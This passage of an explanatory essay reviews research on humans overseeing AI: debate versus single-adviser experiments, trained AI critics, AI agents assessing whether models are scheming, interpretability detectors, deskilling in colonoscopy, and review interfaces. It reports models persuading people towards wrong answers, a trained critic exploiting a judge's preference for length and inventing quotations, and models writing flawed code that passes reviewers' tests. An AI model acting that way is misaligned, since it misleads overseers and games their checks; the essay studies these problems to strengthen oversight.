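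Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study, though two others did worse than nearly everyone. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the AI's answer may mostly have replaced what people would have found out for themselves.

Recchia and colleagues see a similar risk in safety testing. Researchers testing whether a model is honest already know how it will describe itself, and they may expect a model that is competent at everything else to be competent at this too. That expectation could affect how they interpret the test results even if they see no AI answer. The two studies did not test this directly.

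### One adviser or two

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a less capable person or model decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Both methods give the reviewer interpretations, but in debate the interpretations conflict, and each debater has a reason to point out what the other left out. Proponents of debate hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute.

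*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the AI advisers could read the story, but the human reviewers and AI judges had a tool that showed whether each quotation was genuine.

| What they received | Human accuracy | AI judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
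| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two advisers in a debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by having each one generate several arguments and selecting the one most likely to convince. More persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. The second result can arise if persuasiveness increases the judge's acceptance of wrong advice more than its acceptance of correct advice. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that accepted 80 per cent of correct advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice would be right 70 per cent of the time. If a more persuasive adviser raised those acceptance rates to 90 and 60 per cent, accuracy would fall to 65 per cent. An adviser that always convinced the judge would reduce it to 50 per cent.

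That comparison did not include human judges, but people are also vulnerable to a persuasive single adviser. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people taking a paid quiz towards a given answer, and was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to succeed. Quiz-takers became more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges of claims about Covid and climate showed the same pattern with a single adviser, while debate gave smaller gains and carried less risk.

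However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy for debate to beat. A real assistant normally argues for the answer it thinks is right, and if it is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer can score 90 per cent by agreeing with everything. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which an oversight method beat this more realistic kind of adviser. Hiding the story from the judge also favoured debate, because two opposing advisers are likely to quote more of the relevant evidence than one. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text.

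*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that hid no text. Members of the public were asked to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the two sides.

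| Who decided, and what they received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, a debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but a single adviser did not. This is the best recent evidence that debate can correct human beliefs, though more than half of the improvement only brought the debate group up to chance, because they started below 50 per cent. Working back from the percentages gives a group of about 92 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47 to 68 per cent. Voting did better, and group discussion after the debate added nothing.

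The last two rows of the table also show that deferring to the models is a hard baseline to beat. Without a debate, these models and three other commercial ones chose the true statement 85 to 93 per cent of the time. Anyone who accepted their answers would have done far better than the people who read debates. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether a model's answer can be trusted, so the comparison doesn't make debate useless. But the experiment does not show that debate makes people better judges than the models they might one day have to oversee.

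### Training with a critic

AI judges are easier to test in large numbers, and they matter because developers already use them to supply rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve coding and logic problems, a copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. Unlike Khan's advisers, the solver defended its own answer and the critic was free to agree with it. In three of five pairs of models, the judge did better when given both the critic's response and the solver's defence than when given the defence alone. In those three, the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge got better at identifying wrong ones.

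In the two pairs that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judges in these pairs also did their own checking in fewer of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined. The share fell from between 61 and 82 per cent without a critic to between 16 and 53 per cent with one, because the judges tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Human reviewers could easily do the same with a second opinion. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

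In the same study, one criticism was as useful as a full debate with rebuttals. Using only one criticism would take fewer resources, but the finding applies to judging finished answers, and a critic might have other benefits during training.

Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a critic alongside their mathematics model, with a higher reward for the critic when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Two other changes, asking the judge to compare pairs of solutions and having the model set out its work in numbered steps, did worse than the original training.

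This is the strongest evidence that an AI critic can interrupt the feedback loop, but in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. A 150-word limit solved this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also caution that persuasive but false arguments may be much harder to reject in subjects without verifiable answers.

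### When AI agents do the safety research

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does safety research to help establish that the next is safe. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. They set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that even well-meaning agents could produce an assessment that is convincing but dangerously wrong.

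One of their reasons is that if developers train research agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that human reviewers overlook. Another is that agents may make mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. The name is easy to change once someone notices it, but a reviewer used to human colleagues may not think to check it.

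That second argument is weaker when a reviewer redoes some of the agent's work. If an agent makes mistakes that people don't, a researcher who independently repeats part of the work is unlikely to make the same ones, so the two results would disagree. Unfamiliar errors are a more serious problem for a reviewer who only reads the work.

Correlated evidence is a deeper problem, because it can mislead a reviewer even if every paper she reads is sound on its own terms. Suppose she starts by thinking that a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and then reads ten papers, each reporting that the model passed a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance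 that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability is then about 9 per cent, and another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share training data and weights. These copies can produce papers much faster than anyone can work out what those papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more correlated the agents' work would be than human researchers' work. Their claim that agents' errors are harder to spot than human ones rests mostly on reasoning.

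Reviewers can check the results of many research tasks by running code, verifying a proof or repeating an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for what they call crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success. They worry about fuzzy tasks, in which experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer and human judgment may be systematically wrong.

An agent might test whether a model lies to users and report three lies in 1,000 conversations. A reviewer can confirm the count, rerun the test and check the statistics, but these checks don't establish whether the model would be as honest in real use, where it may have more power and recognise that nobody is testing it. The safety assessment depends on that inference, which she can't check directly without deploying the model. Work that seems clear-cut, such as counting lies, also requires judgement about which conversations to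 test and what counts as a lie.

The reply is convincing for the parts of safety research that have a definite answer, which is a reason for people to spend their limited time on the parts that don't. But it offers little reassurance about the final judgment that a model is safe. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistaken judgment, but the first clear evidence that a model was wrongly judged safe might be harm it causes when already in use.

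Debate might help by breaking a large judgment into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready for this, because some of the smaller questions would still be matters of judgment and nobody has a good way to combine answers that share hidden assumptions.

### One model's account of another

Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies the internal workings of neural networks instead of relying on their behaviour. Its practitioners hope to detect problems that behavioural tests miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, including methods that automate the work or express a model's internal activity in ordinary language.

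A network has far too many internal features for people to examine by hand. In one common approach, researchers collect passages of text that strongly activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description by using it to predict how the feature will activate on new passages. In another approach, researchers train a language model to answer questions about a network's internal activity.

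The human evaluator reads one model's interpretation of another. A radiologist who doubts a written diagnosis can look at the scan, but the evaluator's raw data are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person without further analysis. The evaluator needs more tools to check the interpretation, and some of those tools may also depend on language models.

Suppose a language model labels a feature "deception" because it responds to stories in which characters lie. The label passes its test because it predicts the feature's response to new stories very well. In a safety evaluation, the feature does not activate, and the reviewer concludes that the model being evaluated was honest. But the feature may have nothing to do with whether that model is misleading its own users. A better test would be to alter the feature and see whether the model's honesty changes. Barez and colleagues include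 such causal checks in their survey and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3 per cent, where guessing scores 50, at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model, the method did little better than guessing. Bugs in their training make that model an unusual test case, but a tool that finds planted faults may still miss those that arise by accident. A model that has learned to write flawed programs that pass reviewers' tests may not represent them internally as wrong, so the detector would have nothing to find.

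## Loss of the skill to interpret

A radiologist learns to catch wrong interpretations by reading thousands of scans herself. If software reads every scan first, she may no longer get the practice she needs to keep that skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the work they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Because watching gives her little practice, her control of the plant becomes clumsier and she is slower to recall knowledge she rarely uses. But she has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

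Bainbridge also observed that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. She speculated that a display might be so clear that operators would take it in without effort and learn less about the plant. She based her argument on research on memory and attention, and did not measure operators before and after automation.

Suppose a radiologist gets 98 per cent of 900 easy head scans right and 70 per cent of 100 hard ones, or about 95 per cent overall. Software then takes over the easy scans. Her overall accuracy drops to 70 per cent, although her skill hasn't changed. She also stops seeing the ordinary scans that taught her what normal variation looks like. If her accuracy on hard scans later slips to 60 per cent, that is a loss of skill, but a hospital that tracked only her overall accuracy would see a fall from 95 to 60 per cent and could easily misjudge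 the cause.

Unlike many plant failures, a wrong interpretation sets off no alarm, so the radiologist needs her skill to notice the error as well as to correct it. If she loses that skill, she will also miss the evidence of the loss.

### Lost skill, missing skill and inattention

After working with a machine, people can do worse without it for different reasons. An expert may lose a skill she once had. A trainee may never acquire it, because the software always answered before she had to. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. An expert may also keep her skill but pay less attention, because she is used to a machine pointing things out.

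| Problem | Performance without the machine, while she still uses it on other days | Performance after the machine has gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's lost skill | Worse than before | Recovers with practice, perhaps slowly |
| An expert's inattention | Worse than before | Recovers quickly |
| A trainee's missing skill | Worse than that of people who trained without the machine | Improves only as she learns the work |

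A study that tests experts only while they are still using the machine therefore can't distinguish lost skill from inattention.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI from roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

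The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed. This suggests that any additional growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones, though they found too few advanced adenomas for a precise comparison.

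This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the decline. But Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. A change in patients is harder to rule out, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of cases.

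The last row of the table shows that even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction, although this difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, a pooled analysis of 20 trials, cited in the paper, found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with AI on or off. Or the doctors may have become so much less thorough that the software could not make up for it, since it can mark only what the doctor brings into view. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the control groups of earlier trials had also grown used to AI, which would have exaggerated its benefit. We can't tell from the Polish data which explanation is right.

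Detection fell by 8 and 12 points in the two centres that started with the highest rates, and by about 1 and 4 points in the others. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average, which may explain why detection fell further in some centres than in others. This is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because the researchers did not select the centres for their high rates.

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months or had merely changed their habits. Changed habits seem more likely, since Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. So even if AI caused the whole decline, the study is better evidence of inattention than of lost skill.

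### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The closest follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

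| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after AI. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

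Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would point to inattention. But the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't find more polyps with AI either, so they may never have relied on it much and may have had no decline to recover from.

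A Japanese study also makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a centre that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years. As in Poland, AI remained in use for other patients, but detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss, but there was no sign of a drop like the one in Poland.

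A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes the reassuring interpretation. In the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those working with it, and the letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. This would be a serious problem, but it would arise while doctors are using the AI and so would not be evidence that they lose skill without it. Cancers are also usually harder to miss than tiny growths, so some of the difference may reflect which patients went to which rooms.

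Sánchez classes the loss of unassisted skill as a "signal", a label for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. Sánchez's search found only the Polish study, and the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that also includes a contrary trial, calls the evidence inconsistent. Sánchez also warns against treating the lack of strong evidence as proof of safety, because researchers usually size trials to detect benefits rather than harms.

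The headline of *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the early results as "not good", which overstates the evidence from colonoscopy. The article also cites a survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in the United States worried about losing their skills, but the survey does not show whether that worry is justified.

There is even less evidence on trainees. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI and afterwards showed no significant change from their starting point. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. The trial also had no comparison group that gained the same experience without AI. If a doctor's detection rate rose from 32 to 36 per cent when it would otherwise have reached 40, AI would have slowed her learning, but her record would show only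 improvement. Sánchez lists the effect of early AI access on trainees' reasoning as an open question and proposes a trial that randomises whole residency programmes.

### Whether overseeing agents degrades the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To review an agent, a person needs critical judgment, knowledge of the work and awareness of what the agent is doing. When she hands work to the agent, she does less of the reasoning that maintains these abilities. The more capable the agent, the less she practises and the less ready she is to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that this could worsen the problems of training on human approval, because tired reviewers would reward plans that are easy to skim.

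The evidence they cite supports parts of this argument, but none of it tests the conclusion directly. It includes the Polish study, developers' accounts of how they review agents, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Lower connectivity may mean only that the model made the task easier, not that people became worse at writing by themselves. Developers could also take shortcuts to save time, even if their skills had not faded. Researchers could test the conclusion by measuring how many errors people catch in agents' work before and after six months of reviewing it, and comparing them with people who kept doing the work themselves.

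Much of the cited evidence is about using AI, not overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues can reasonably answer that an agent's user is usually also its reviewer, so if heavy use affects her judgment, it affects her oversight too. The argument is weaker for someone whose only job is to examine agents' work. She practises finding errors every day and might get better at it, provided she learns which of her approvals were mistakes.

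They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people's skills will decline.

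### Skills that can lapse, and skills that AI can teach

Some skills become less important as technology improves. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

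The same could be true of spotting adenomas unaided if AI were always available. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) studied more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill.

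How much a lost skill matters depends partly on how often doctors have to work without the machine. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland, average detection improves if AI is on for more than about 43 per cent of colonoscopies. But that assumes the 8.1-point gain is relative to doctors who had never used AI. In Poland, detection with AI on was lower than it had been before AI arrived, so on those figures even using AI for every colonoscopy would not make up for the loss.

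Chehade's example also differs from interpretation because a surgeon can usually see that a keyhole operation has gone wrong, while a radiologist may need the skill she has lost to see that a diagnosis is wrong. It is safer to let that skill lapse where something else, such as a routine biopsy, would reveal the machine's mistakes.

AI might also help people learn to interpret evidence. Bainbridge wrote that knowledge of an industrial plant develops only through use and feedback. If a trainee commits to her own reading before she sees the software's, she gets feedback in seconds, while a biopsy result may take days. The Norwegian trial did not test this, because the software marked polyps while the doctors were still looking for them.

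The value of such feedback depends on how much better the software is than the person. Suppose the software is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a trainee on 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time, so the trainee has good reason to look again and work out what she missed. For an expert who is also right 95 per cent of the time, the software is right in only half of their disagreements, so she would need other evidence to know whether to learn from its answer.

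## Ways to keep reviewers interpreting the evidence

Committing to her own interpretation before seeing the software's might also protect an experienced reviewer, because the software's answer can't influence a judgment she has already made. Other remedies don't change the order of work, but make the software's answer easier to check, withhold it, slow down her acceptance of it, or test whether she is still examining the evidence.

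### Judging first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show reviewers the software's output. In their study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the output from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise them.

The software put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60 per cent likely. Findings just above and just below that cut-off should be similar, so comparing how reviewers judged them gives a rough measure of the triangle's influence.

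| Software's confidence | Reported by radiologists who saw the output first | Reported by radiologists who judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

Radiologists who judged before seeing the output hardly ever changed their minds afterwards, so their 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the two sets of findings. The rise was 28 points among those who saw the output first, so the triangle itself probably accounts for about 13 points. Most of the effect came from findings that didn't need urgent care.

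Judging first reduced anchoring but did not make the radiologists more accurate. Those who judged first were right on 90 per cent of findings, compared with 91 per cent for the other group and 94 per cent for the software alone. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they did better than the other group when the software was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and worse when it was right (94 against 96). These differences are within the margin of error. Taken at face value, they mean that judging first improves accuracy only if the software is wrong more than a third of the time.

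One reason is that the radiologists made little use of their second look. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the software disagreed. This matters because an independent judgment is useful mainly for exposing disagreements. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software. The procedure seemed to take no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though with 19 people a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

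Physicians revised their answers more readily when the system set out the disagreement. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs, listed where the two differed and commented on each difference. Forty-three physicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 27 saw it first. In the first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

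Physicians who answered first scored 82 per cent overall and those who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This is to be expected when the AI diagnoses better than the physicians, because being drawn towards its answer then usually helps. The researchers planted no errors, so we can't tell from this trial which order protects better against wrong advice.

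Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians' answers could influence the system's analysis. Physicians who answered first pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often started from them. A physician may then mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion. This is easy to fix by running the model on the case alone and storing its answer until she has given hers.

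Judging first can also lead people to make more use of good advice. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People without AI got 33 per cent right, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49 per cent, and people who had a chance to answer alone before consulting it got 67 per cent. The last group also asked ChatGPT twice as many questions. Hussein Keke and colleagues think a first attempt helps people notice when their intuition conflicts with the AI's answer. But ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so anyone who deferred to them would have done well. The result is therefore relevant to the problem in Goh's trial, where physicians benefited little from a model that outperformed them, but not to automation bias.

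The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experienced graders, in four workshops, to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups then decided this was inefficient, and some participants felt frustrated or useless. One blamed the layout, which looked so much like ordinary marking that it brought back old habits.

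Experts may well interpret the evidence for themselves without prompting, but only while they have time. If an organisation bought the machine to save labour, a full independent reading cancels the saving. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of AI for lung scans, found that radiologists who consulted the AI after their own reading were about 2 percentage points more sensitive than those who used it throughout, but took longer.

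Independent reading is easiest to provide where two people already read every case. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, halving the number of independent human readings. Cancer detection held steady, but arbitration, in which clinicians settle cases where the readers disagree, rose by 38 per cent.

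### Links to the evidence

Where a second full reading would take too long, a designer can make the machine's answer quicker to check. A court in Los Angeles has this problem with default judgments, which it grants to a creditor when the debtor doesn't respond to the claim. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a case file is about 55 pages long.

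*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for these reviews built on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the most relevant pages and copies out the key passages. Ordinary software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation, citing the passages that remain. The reviewer sees a verdict ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and the quotations, each linked to its page.

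In a randomised trial, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, half of them with the assistant and half without. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct on five of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
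| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% | 26% |

Accuracy rose by 6.0 per cent in relative terms, with the average error rate falling from about 12 to 6 per cent. Students also took about 13 seconds less on each requirement. The significant gains in accuracy were on the first three requirements, where students otherwise had to search many pages for one fact.

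Students with the assistant also scored about one point higher than they would have by simply deferring to it. That margin may be chance, but many reviewers in earlier experiments did worse than deference would have. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they also accepted some that students without it avoided. The evidence is very thin on the most serious defects, those that should have stopped the judgment altogether, because there were only 11 such cases. Students with the assistant rejected nine of them, and students without it rejected eight.

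The trial can't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group received the verdicts without them, but there are good reasons to think they mattered. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence from those that help them understand the AI. An explanation is usually the second kind. It gives a radiologist the software's reason for calling a patch blood, and she needs most of her diagnostic skill to judge whether that reason is any good. A quotation is raw data, and the reviewer has only a narrow question to answer. If the assistant reports a last payment on 4 December 2022, the reviewer checks whether the cited sentence gives that date.

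This makes the check far more informative than judging whether an agent's steps look reasonable, which raised a reviewer's confidence only from 50 to 54 per cent in the earlier example. If cited passages support 98 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, reading one that supports the claim raises her confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest using such assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

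All this works only if the reviewer reads the passage. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers listed sources. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The Los Angeles assistant prints the quotation beside the verdict, which is safer than a numbered link that the reviewer has to open.

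Wickens describes a similar result from air traffic control experiments with 48 people who had worked in the field. A computer aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. It was perfectly reliable for several sessions, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in conflict with another. Half the participants had an extra display of raw data, a side view of the aircraft with their altitudes, which the usual radar view doesn't show. The extra display greatly reduced the damage from that first failure. People who had it could see where the bad recommendation would lead.

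Links help less with omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) addresses this problem for depositions, the sworn testimony lawyers take before a trial. Its transcripts average about 3,760 lines. A language model breaks the transcript into single facts, each with its page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, so the lawyer gets a list of what the summary left out.

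The prototype also checks whether each citation fully supports its claim. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy as worth $10 million. The cited lines mention the $10 million but not life insurance, so the program marks the citation as insufficient, whereas a lawyer skimming for the figure would probably have accepted it.

But the model also interprets the evidence when it compiles the list of facts. If it overlooks an awkward admission, the admission will be missing from both the list and the summary, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. Farzi and colleagues present a demonstration but don't test whether it helps lawyers find more errors. An easy test would be to delete known facts from good summaries and count how many the lawyers restore.

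### Evidence for and against

With links, the reviewer still starts from a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes this conventional approach as "recommend and defend". In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative, "evaluative AI", which removes the recommendation. The person chooses a hypothesis, and the machine shows the evidence for and against it. The radiologist could ask about haemorrhage, then about calcification, and would have to weigh the two herself. The idea resembles debate between AI models, except that no part of the system argues for one side.

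Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures each piece of evidence *x* by how much it favours a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. If 60 per cent of patients with a bleed have had a recent fall, compared with 20 per cent of those without a bleed, a fall has weight log 3. If 50 per cent of patients with a bleed take no blood thinners, compared with 75 per cent of those without, taking none has weight log ⅔. When pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, so these two together give log 2 and double the odds of a bleed. The screen shows both bars, and the reader adds them.

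In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Its prediction, with evidence for that prediction | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for its prediction, but not the prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

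Showing evidence for every price reduced wrong agreement with the model by about 21 percentage points and raised wrong disagreement by about 7. People took no longer, and their stated probabilities were slightly more accurate. Whether the new display leads to more right answers overall depends on how often the model is wrong. If everyone who avoided a wrong agreement chose the right price instead, it would do so whenever the model was wrong more than 24 per cent of the time. But there were two other prices to choose from, so some of those people will have chosen the wrong one. If half did, the threshold is 39 per cent. The model was wrong 50 per cent of the time in the experiment, which favoured the new display.

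Hiding the verdict also does little when the evidence misleads, because a sufficiently one-sided display works as a recommendation. For one house, all the displayed evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. In a follow-up in which people explained their choices, everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared error of the estimates, so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

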